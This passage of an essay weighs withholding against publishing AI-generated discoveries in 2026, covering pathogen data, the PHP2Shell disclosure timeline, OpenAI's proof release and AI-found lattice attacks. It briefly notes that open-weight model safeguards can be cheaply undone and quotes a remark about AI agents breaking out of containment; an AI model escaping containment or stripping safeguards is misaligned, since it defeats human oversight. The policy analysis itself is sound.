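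Access to data can also be restricted. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data, leaving nearly everything else open, and regularly reviewing whether the restrictions still make sense. Experiments by Maiwald and colleagues give this some support. When they left only certain groups of viruses out of the training data, the models mostly got worse at those groups and hardly changed on others, so a model doesn't seem to pick up the missing skill from related data. A restriction could therefore be narrow and still work. But it can do little about sequences already on thousands of computers, so it would mainly matter for data that laboratories have yet to produce.

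### The open-science objection

Scientists who object to withholding findings do so on practical grounds as well as on principle. A result that others can't reproduce is a poor basis for further work, including work on defences, and *Science* turned down the screening paper for that reason. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's white paper *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) adds that these tools could greatly benefit vaccines, farming and medicine, and recommends restrictions in proportion to the risk. Even Jacob Beal, who found the fault in his own company's screening software and helped to write the *Science* paper, told The Tech that his biggest worry was "people overreacting and trying to shut everything down".

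Gatekeepers also favour people they recognise. A committee can check a professor at a well-known university in minutes, but may not know how to assess a public health laboratory in a country none of its members has visited, even though that laboratory may be the first to encounter a new virus. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is planning restricted access for its own AI system and calls fair access for responsible users everywhere a key challenge. It proposes writing down clear, objective criteria beforehand, and discussed the problem with the World Health Organization's African office at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

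Those who favour restrictions reply that they want very few of them. The *Science* article on data proposes keeping almost all data open, and the IBBIS scheme covers only part of one paper. They also think it is a bad policy to wait for proof of misuse when a single case could cause a pandemic. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* recommends weighing a model's risks and benefits before there is anything to withhold, since these models increasingly predict results that once took long laboratory experiments.

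I find the reply persuasive for small, specific things such as the IBBIS files, where the harm is easy to describe and an honest researcher loses a few weeks at most. It is weaker for whole models, because the loss to medicine is larger and the most common safeguard for open-weight models can be undone for very little money.

How much scientists can safely publish depends largely on how hard it remains to make what a model designs. Alexanian observes that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody produces it, so a check at that point catches dangerous orders wherever the idea came from. Better checks therefore let scientists publish more. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) likewise calls DNA screening a critical control point and supports keeping the openness that research depends on. Diggans, whose company does the screening, welcomed Wittmann's statement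 that it shouldn't be the only defence. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework under which federal research money would go only to DNA suppliers that screen their orders. Officials were rewriting that framework when the *Science* paper came out.

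## Software flaws found by AI: withholding until the repair is ready

The details of a software flaw are easier to withhold sensibly than those of a virus or a toxic molecule, because someone can repair the flaw. Once users have installed the repair, the details can hurt few people, so those who know about the flaw can set a date for publishing them. Security researchers have worked this way for decades. In 2026 AI models began finding flaws faster than people could repair them, which made the usual timetable hard to keep.

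### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a way to take over any web server that runs a certain program. Coordinated disclosure usually goes like this.

1. The researcher privately sends the program's maintainers enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. The maintainers confirm it and agree on a publication date with her.
3. They write a repair, called a patch, and test whether it breaks anything else.
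4. If other companies package or host the program, the maintainers may give them the patch early under an embargo, a promise to stay silent until a set hour.
5. At that hour the maintainers release the patch with a warning. The researcher publishes the details then or soon after.

Withholding details of a flaw until the repair is ready depends largely on goodwill. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) offers sample replies for people who maintain software in their spare time, and advises them to answer quickly and promise only what they can deliver. It notes that GitHub's form for private reports has no field for an embargo date.

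A deadline for publishing a flaw protects the public from maintainers who never repair it. The best-known deadline is set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. If it finds that attackers are already using the flaw, it waits only seven days. It has made five exceptions in 12 years. AI companies now report flaws to maintainers too. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its AI agents find in other people's software.

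The debate over whether to wait at all predates computers. After the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked England's most trusted locks in London in 1851, a book based on his work defended explaining such methods, arguing that burglars already knew more than he could teach them. Supporters of full disclosure, who publish a flaw as soon as they find it, make a similar argument about hackers. They add that a software company has little reason to fix a flaw quickly while its customers don't know about it. From 1993, many of them posted their findings on the Bugtraq mailing list.

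In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called this practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote Code Red, a worm that spread by itself from server to server. Code Red infected more than 350,000 servers in one day that July. Microsoft had released the patch about a month earlier, so the worm was also evidence that a patch doesn't help until people install it. The 90-day deadline is a compromise between the two camps, and it works only if attackers don't find the flaw first.

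### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model as well as the software flaws it had found. The company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that selected organisations would instead use the model to secure important software.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or over 200 a day. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Finding flaws far faster than people can patch them creates some danger, because each unpatched flaw is another secret to guard and a list of thousands would be very valuable to a thief.

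In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, or turning them into working attacks, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders need the ability to exploit flaws mostly to learn which ones are urgent, while attackers need it for everything they do, so the review gives some support to restricting the model. It also suggests that the restriction could be useful until about November, when other developers would have a model this good if they merely kept to the trend.

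Anthropic, a private company, had decided whose software to protect first. A hospital supplier or foreign government outside the programme had no access to the model and no one to appeal to. Anthropic's best defence is that a patch to widely used software also protects people who have never heard of Glasswing, but this doesn't help organisations that depend on specialised programs of their own. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, after work with the US government, open-source maintainers and others. The expansion made the selection less arbitrary, but Anthropic still decided whom to include.

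A week later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. For the previous nine weeks, only chosen partners had had access to a model of this class. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation.

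### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Under certain conditions, two critical flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run programs on a server without logging in.

| Date | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of one flaw | |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI separately report it | 0 |
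| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack | 13 |
| 25 September | Developers propose a repair | 45 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack | 67 |
| 18 October | Developers finish the repair | 68 |
| 20 October | The secret leaks | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the repair, a day early | 71 |

The first two years of this case are its best argument for deadlines. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the developer noticed the problem while repairing something else. Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Because no outsider had reported the flaw, the team had no outside deadline.

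That changed when the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July. It was working under a programme in which engineers review findings before they reach a project's maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Calif found a working attack with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Wiz, another security company, discovered both flaws independently. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the audits used Google's models as well as OpenAI's. Repairing the flaw became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security.

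The embargo held for ten weeks. The developers wrote a repair that changed 390 files, distributors packaged it, and companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved "almost pulled it off".

The embargo broke two days before the planned release. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Alexandre Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous forum post, leaked screenshots of an attack tool and a public confirmation by the security firm watchTowr. Calif had also published a demonstration video by mistake. The foundation believes that copies of the video sped up other people's work on attacks, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum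 user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes a user who hadn't known of any restrictions. In the unilateralist's curse, somebody weighs the matter and decides to publish, but a secret this widely shared can also get out by accident.

After the leaks, the foundation moved the release a day earlier. It couldn't publish the repair at once because people were still packaging it. Early on 21 October, before the new release time, the software distributor Chainguard shipped the repair to its own users. Attackers could then study it while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up. The foundation had found no working attack among the tools it saw circulating the evening before. Even if Lorenc was right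 about the attacks, he protected his own users at some risk to everyone else.

The leak wasn't much use to defenders either. Daubois says that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most details, and that the precaution people repeated most often applied to only one of the two flaws. Anyone who relied on it alone was still exposed to the other. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, operators were trying to find out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had installed.

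Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that the downtime was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had hacked these sites.

Attackers made many attempts to use the flaws, but few are known to have succeeded. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's report of an attempt on 17 October, three days before the public leak, so either somebody had found the flaw separately or the details had already leaked. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that decoy servers recorded their first attempt about 16 hours before the patch, and attempts from only nine internet addresses in 48 hours. Nobody can break into these decoys, so they measure interest, not success. Arghire (2026),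 in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the release. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of attacks succeeding on a large scale.

In December Irei asked whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins is consistent with either an overreaction or a successful defence, and a careful intruder can go unnoticed for months. Given what people knew on 21 October, going offline for a day seems reasonable. The ten weeks of secrecy probably mattered much more than the final day. If the flaw had leaked in August, before a repair existed, site owners would have had to choose between weeks offline and weeks of exposure.

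### How long a flaw stays secret now

Ninety days is a safe delay only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time. If others have a 20% chance of finding it each year, the chance of it staying secret for 90 days is about 95%. If they have a 20% chance each week, the chance of it staying secret that long falls to about 6%.

PHP is an example of simultaneous discovery. The flaws had survived for years before three groups reported them within two weeks. Calif and OpenAI were working on the same programme, so their reports are weaker evidence than Wiz's. All three were also auditing a prominent project after new models had made such audits worthwhile. Flaws in an obscure program would probably go undiscovered for longer.

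Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules in response to AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI has raised the risk that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same flaw. Her team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. This used to take an expert some time. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time. Since 2021 Project Zero had given users an extra 30 days to install a patch before publishing the details. In November it dropped that period, which Silvanovich says can create "a false sense of secrecy".

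Project Zero's 90-day limit will drop to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. PHP would have missed both new deadlines. Counting from Calif's report, a 60-day limit would have made the details public on 10 October, 11 days before the patch, and a 30-day limit on 10 September, about two weeks before the developers proposed a repair. Project Zero can make an exception when publication would cause harm on a huge scale, and PHP would have had a strong claim to one. The rule has needed five exceptions in 12 years, but it may soon need many more if AI makes widespread flaws common.

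Shorter deadlines make sense if repairs can speed up as well. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that found 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. People still have to decide whether such patches are safe to release. At PHP a person makes every decision, and between July and October the team published 15 flaws and rejected over 100 other reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team's hardest problem in 2024 was choosing between repairs that each broke something, and it would still have had to make that choice if patches had arrived faster.

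OpenAI has proposed a procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a repair, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others get a head start.
3. Governments join the response.
4. The maintainers inform a wider circle of distributors and operators.
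5. After the release, everyone helps users install the patch.

The plan weighs an organisation's protective role, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final choice about whom to protect first, whereas in Glasswing the AI company did. However, each organisation that gets time to prepare could also leak the flaw. OpenAI is asking maintainers and others how to balance preparation against the risk of leaks and how long the secrecy should last. Its co-founder Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, expects typical attackers to become more capable within months, which is a reason to keep the period short.

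Some computers will stay vulnerable whatever the deadline. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. For the owners of those systems, the danger began when the embargo ended. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to repair systems that they own or may legally manage but can't log in to. That might repair some forgotten servers, but it would also give governments a reason to hold on to working attacks after everyone else had patched.

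## OpenAI's unreleased proofs and their publication in 2026

For fifteen days in the autumn of 2026, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but could not read the solutions. This is the closest real counterpart to the artifact, because one company held many mostly correct proofs that hardly anyone could follow. OpenAI used the delay to decide how to present its results. Unlike in the PHP embargo, nobody had anything to repair.

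### From ten results to several hundred

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems in fields ranging from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the solutions using computation that would have cost a customer about $2,000. People worked with the model to write up the arguments, and the model then translated each one into Lean.

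OpenAI began training a newer model on 28 August, and within weeks the company had a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution. The proof shows that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach a point in finite time where the equations break down. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, put the computing cost at $15 million or more and thought that probably no human had yet read and understood the 166-page proof.

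The proof also led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published an account of the part he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic played, which differs substantially from OpenAI's account. Both sides agree that the work built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Aaronson didn't try to settle the dispute, but he wrote that OpenAI seemed to have joined in with vastly greater resources after hearing of other people's progress, and that some might call this "unsportsmanlike".

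The Fields medallists' declaration, with its complaints about rushed announcements and missing citations, also dates from September. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by the 22nd, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians and the company agreed that they would form an independent group instead, AGMAI, and the mathematicians invited others to join. AGMAI has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. The group became public on 21 September, the day OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 problems.

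Hairer thought AI companies might ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. He joined partly because mathematicians who had complained about careless releases could hardly refuse to say how to do better. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "a bunch of out of touch luddites". Jerome Buzzi, unconvinced, replied in a comment on the post that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians if they had cared at all about academic standards.

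### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September. It recommended that a mathematician who fully understands a result post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians always have. It made a longer list of recommendations for proofs that nobody understands yet. OpenAI released its results a week later and followed part of that list.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
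|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, and called such tests important for developing scientific tools |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Included citations, and promised better ones in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
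| Check proofs formally as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean certificates for 42% |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Fund efforts to understand the proofs, with existing non-profits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

In a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accused OpenAI of ignoring "the central premise" of AGMAI's position. The accusation is half right, because OpenAI did ignore AGMAI's top recommendation, which was to stop testing. But AGMAI had also written that a company with significant results should release them as soon as possible, and OpenAI did that. AGMAI meant this advice for companies that already had proofs and so could no longer comply with the request not to look for them.

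### The release of 6 October

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sorted the papers into 372 groups, one for each problem. Leech and colleagues, who examined the release four days later, provide the best early count. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%, or about 100. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. The release covered 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models ranked as most important.

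By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. These changes affect fewer than one problem in twenty, even if each concerned a different problem. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in new mathematics. Both numbers are best treated as minimums, because four days is a short time to read 722 papers. The share with Lean certificates should have grown, because OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them.

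OpenAI later disclosed the number of attempts, which showed that the model had solved 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9%. The company's earlier announcement had implied a success rate of 45%. The rate may have dropped only because OpenAI had moved on to harder or less carefully chosen problems. Still, anyone who had seen only the successes would have greatly overestimated the model, which is a good reason for AGMAI's request to report failures.

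Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI wrote that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof alone. A rival with a comparable model could therefore have repeated the exercise quite cheaply, so OpenAI couldn't have kept these theorems to itself for long.

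One of the released papers, at 199 pages, concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The unknown zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing slice of it. The new proof rules out a quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for it to mean something other than this result. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), reprinting a New York Times report, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that one of the released proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

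The papers were hard to read. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than a known method does. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career, and Aaronson, her husband, published the messages she sent him that night. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She said its citations were often irrelevant and called its central construction "some alien craziness". When she asked Astra for two properties of that construction, it had to piece them together from claims all over the paper. She added that "of course there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

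Moshkovitz is about as well prepared to read this proof as anyone. Her experience suggests that the artifact's finders would need AI to read it, even with a perfect dictionary. They would then have to trust both the artifact's author and the AI, without being able to check the purposes of either.

### What two weeks of waiting achieved

OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, so it can't have held any of the model's proofs for more than 39 days. Many were much newer. The manuscripts in Aaronson's list of favourites are dated between 23 September and 5 October, although the model may have found some of the proofs before anyone prepared a paper. GCHQ has kept discoveries secret for much longer.

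The delay gave AGMAI time to survey mathematicians and write recommendations, which improved the release in some ways. Without them, OpenAI might not have reported how many problems the model failed to solve. But a week was too short to make hundreds of machine-written papers readable, as Moshkovitz discovered.

The drawback was that OpenAI had announced the solutions existed without giving details, so a doctoral student working on a well-known problem in late September couldn't tell whether to carry on. In this respect, a partial announcement was worse than either full publication or silence. Google had a reason to announce its quantum attack this way, since owners of vulnerable systems needed to act quickly, but an unspecified theorem in number theory didn't require urgent action from anyone.

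### The shepherds

OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each of three discoveries. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, noted that the shepherds already had the work when OpenAI announced it.

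The three discoveries were in different fields. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about waves, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Another refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time needed to solve a certain logic problem. The third concerns the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei. AGMAI's late-October call for the immediate release of a further result probably referred to the local smoothing proof, because it was the only one of the three that OpenAI classed as mathematics.

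The physics result shows how a staged release can go wrong. The shepherds released the Lean code, a validation and an assessment only after OpenAI's announcement, according to Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writing on the blog that also carries *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory*. He called the episode a "publicity stunt". Using shepherds makes more sense if they finish their assessment before the company publicises the result, so that the claim is checked before the public hears it.

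### Reasons to hold back

The central argument for caution is that mathematics exists to produce human understanding. AGMAI describes a long-standing norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AI now allows people to publish proofs without doing any of these things. AGMAI therefore says companies should pay for the work of understanding but not direct it.

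This argument supports only a short delay for the holder to add a clear introduction and precise statements, because outsiders can't start to understand a proof until they can read it. AGMAI's members evidently saw this. They wanted formal checks wherever possible, but if a check would cause an unacceptable delay, they preferred that the company publish and say plainly what remained unchecked.

Attribution also takes time. AGMAI asked companies to cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model had found it independently. People care about credit, as the Navier–Stokes dispute shows, because a company that can spend $15 million on one problem can solve it before the researchers whose work made it solvable. A careful literature search would probably take days or weeks, and waiting for it seems unlikely to harm anyone.

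The Straits Times reports that experts expect the upheaval to affect students most, especially graduate students about to join the profession. Aaronson wrote in September that when his own students want to discuss their careers, "I no longer have any clue what to tell them".

Aaronson's post came out three weeks before the October release, so the release can't have caused this worry. Withholding the proofs for longer would hardly have eased it, because students' prospects depend on what the models can do and on whether universities still hire people to do mathematics. András Juhász pointed out that the question of hiring is separate from the question of what research is for. Universities could help students by changing how they train and employ mathematicians.

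AHM objected mainly to OpenAI's power. It called the release of over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI alone had chosen the problems, the date, the format and the website, and nobody outside the company could use the model. But withholding the proofs would have made this imbalance worse, because only OpenAI's staff could then have built on them. AHM's complaint supports giving outsiders access to the model, or not doing the work at all.

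### Reasons to publish

OpenAI wrote that it wanted the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge", and other people started using them almost immediately. By 10 October someone had written a paper that followed up the zeta function result, and four other papers in the release cited it.

Other results also depend on each other. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page argument relies on two other new theorems from the same release. If OpenAI had held back either of them, nobody outside the company could have checked the proof, which settles what Aaronson calls arguably the biggest open problem in its field. The finders of the artifact would have the same difficulty if they published only the theorems they considered safe, since the proof of a safe theorem may need a lemma from a dangerous one.

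Publication also lets everyone start reading at the same time. Moshkovitz was reading the Unique Games proof on the evening it came out, and anyone else interested could do the same. If OpenAI had consulted specialists field by field, the first readers would have been the ones it happened to know. The shepherds have this kind of head start over their colleagues, though a lead of a few weeks probably matters little.

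Anyone is also free to work on open problems, as Aaronson told the critics. He complained that they have shown a benefit only to mathematicians' careers, not to the public. That is a little unfair to AGMAI, whose concern for understanding isn't merely self-interest, because a proof that people understand is more useful to engineers and physicists too. But I think he is right that none of the critics gave the public a reason to prefer that a true theorem remain unknown.

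All of these arguments would apply even to a theorem that could never hurt anyone. Nearly the whole dispute was therefore about something other than safety, judging by the test of whether the holder would still withhold a harmless finding.

Aaronson was alarmed about the safety of the models, not the proofs. In September he recalled that his most sceptical colleagues used to say they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems, and he wrote that this had now happened. Keeping the proofs secret would not help control such models. It would make them harder for outsiders to assess, because published results and the number of failed attempts are some of the best evidence of what an unreleased model can do.

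### Did anyone check the results for danger?

OpenAI's announcement of 6 October covers the repository, citations, Lean files, computing costs and future workshops, but it doesn't mention a check for dangerous uses. OpenAI could have screened the results privately. It came closest to giving a safety reason on 21 September, when it wrote that new mathematics "may result in a wide range of applications" and concluded that responsible development and deployment mattered "beyond mathematics itself". But that statement was about making the model's abilities available, not about whether a particular theorem might be harmful.

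None of the five steps that AGMAI recommended for an initial release concerns misuse either. The group wanted companies to help people identify possible applications, but as part of the work after publication. The omission is understandable, because its nine members are mathematicians and physicists, and OpenAI had asked them how to present results to their own profession. Hairer mentions that they accepted "the obvious confidentiality requirements", so they may have discussed more than they published.

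An outsider can at least look for results that might have worried a screener. Some of the papers describe faster algorithms, which could help people with good and bad aims alike. One improves on the fast Fourier transform, whose running time grows as the number of measurements times its logarithm. In the new running time, according to Aaronson, the logarithm is raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For a million measurements, the new method would on paper save less than a hundred-thousandth of one step out of about 20 million. The theorem is a remarkable achievement, but it has no practical use, harmful or beneficial.

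The matrix multiplication result is important to AI training. The number of steps for multiplying two tables with *n* rows and columns now grows as *n*^2.25, compared with roughly *n*^2.373 for the best earlier method. For 10,000 rows, the formulas suggest about a threefold reduction in steps. However, they ignore fixed overheads, which are so large in the fastest earlier methods that nobody uses them. The new method probably has the same problem. A practical version would make AI training cheaper for everyone, including people who shouldn't have powerful models.

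Leech and colleagues rate the zeta function proof as having no practical value, although it sounds relevant to encryption because it concerns primes. It guarantees that some tests for whether a number is prime are accurate, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast and work well.

A basic check would have been quick. An expert spending ten minutes on the statement of each of the 372 problems would need 62 hours, and a team of four could finish in about two days. Cryptographers and engineers could have flagged anything that made a hard calculation practical. Judging by the results above, they would probably have cleared nearly everything and delayed the release only slightly.

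Such a check would still miss a dangerous method inside the proof of a harmless statement. Moshkovitz reports that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new kind of code. Nobody could have said on 6 October what else that code might be good for, and a reviewer who saw only the theorem wouldn't have known the code existed. Someone has to understand the proof to find such a danger. Humans would have needed months, during which a rival might well have published the same result, so in practice an AI model would have done most of the work.

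OpenAI has kept discoveries about encryption unpublished, so it evidently considers danger in some cases. The October release may therefore contain only results the company thought harmless, but readers cannot tell from the announcement whether anyone made that judgment.

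## AI-found attacks on encryption in 2026

An attack on encryption can hurt people, for example by exposing a hospital's records, whereas no one has shown that any of the theorems OpenAI published on 6 October could. In the week of 30 November, AI companies announced two sets of findings about encryption. Anthropic published the full set on systems meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the other set secret because it concerns systems that people rely on now.

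### Why weak encryption takes years to replace

Nobody has proved that any widely used public-key system is secure. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into primes. Elliptic curve cryptography, long the default in browsers and messaging apps, works like the key exchange with 11 and 2 but uses points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers, which allows much shorter keys. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but nobody knows how hard that problem is. Cryptographers trust that it is hard because capable people have tried for decades to solve it and failed.

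A large enough quantum computer would solve the math problems that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on. Nobody has built one yet, but in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements for both. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

The PHP developers could repair their flaw in ten weeks because they controlled the program, but nobody controls an encryption system in that way. The devices at both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and an organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old one. Hurst's example is a military command system whose owners may keep the equipment running for decades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in June President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch. The most important systems have to change their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures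 by 2031.

Even a quick replacement can't protect messages that people have already sent. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now so that they can read it once they have the means. Unlike a flaw in PHP, which does no more harm once everyone has installed the patch, a broken cipher keeps exposing old messages for as long as their contents matter.

### What a lattice problem is

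A lattice is a regular grid of points. You can describe a flat one with two steps, and its points are all those you can reach by combining them. For example, the steps could be (3, 1), meaning three across and one up, and (−1, 2), meaning one back and two up. The steps (12, 11) and (7, 7) reach exactly the same points, but they are longer and run in almost the same direction.

Someone who knows only the long steps can get the shortest one in the grid by taking (7, 7) five times and undoing (12, 11) three times, which leaves (−1, 2). A computer finds this combination instantly in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best published methods would take longer than anyone can wait.

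In a simple lattice cipher, the receiver keeps the short steps private and publishes long ones. The sender picks a grid point that stands for the message and moves it slightly off the grid. The receiver can easily find the nearest grid point using the short steps, but an eavesdropper who has only the long steps can't. ML-KEM uses equations with small errors instead of steps on a grid, but an attacker faces much the same problem.

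Describing a grid in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which a fixed rule generates most of the numbers from a few. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but it also gives an attacker a rule to exploit. Unstructured lattices are slower and may be harder to attack.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all produced with unreleased Claude models. Three strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

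| Size *n* | Polynomial, such as *n*³ | Quasi-polynomial, such as *n*^(log₂ *n*) | Exponential, 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

These formulas show only how the amount of computation grows. The actual algorithm needs far more computation than they suggest, because its exponent also increases with the number of structured blocks in the lattice. ML-KEM uses blocks of size 256, with two blocks in its smallest version and four in its largest. The new algorithm's advantage appears as the blocks get bigger, but ML-KEM's designers raise its security by adding more blocks of the same size.

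That explanation comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. If a computer had performed a trillion trillion operations every second since the Big Bang, the total would have only 42 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation than the new one, and even those are far from feasible.

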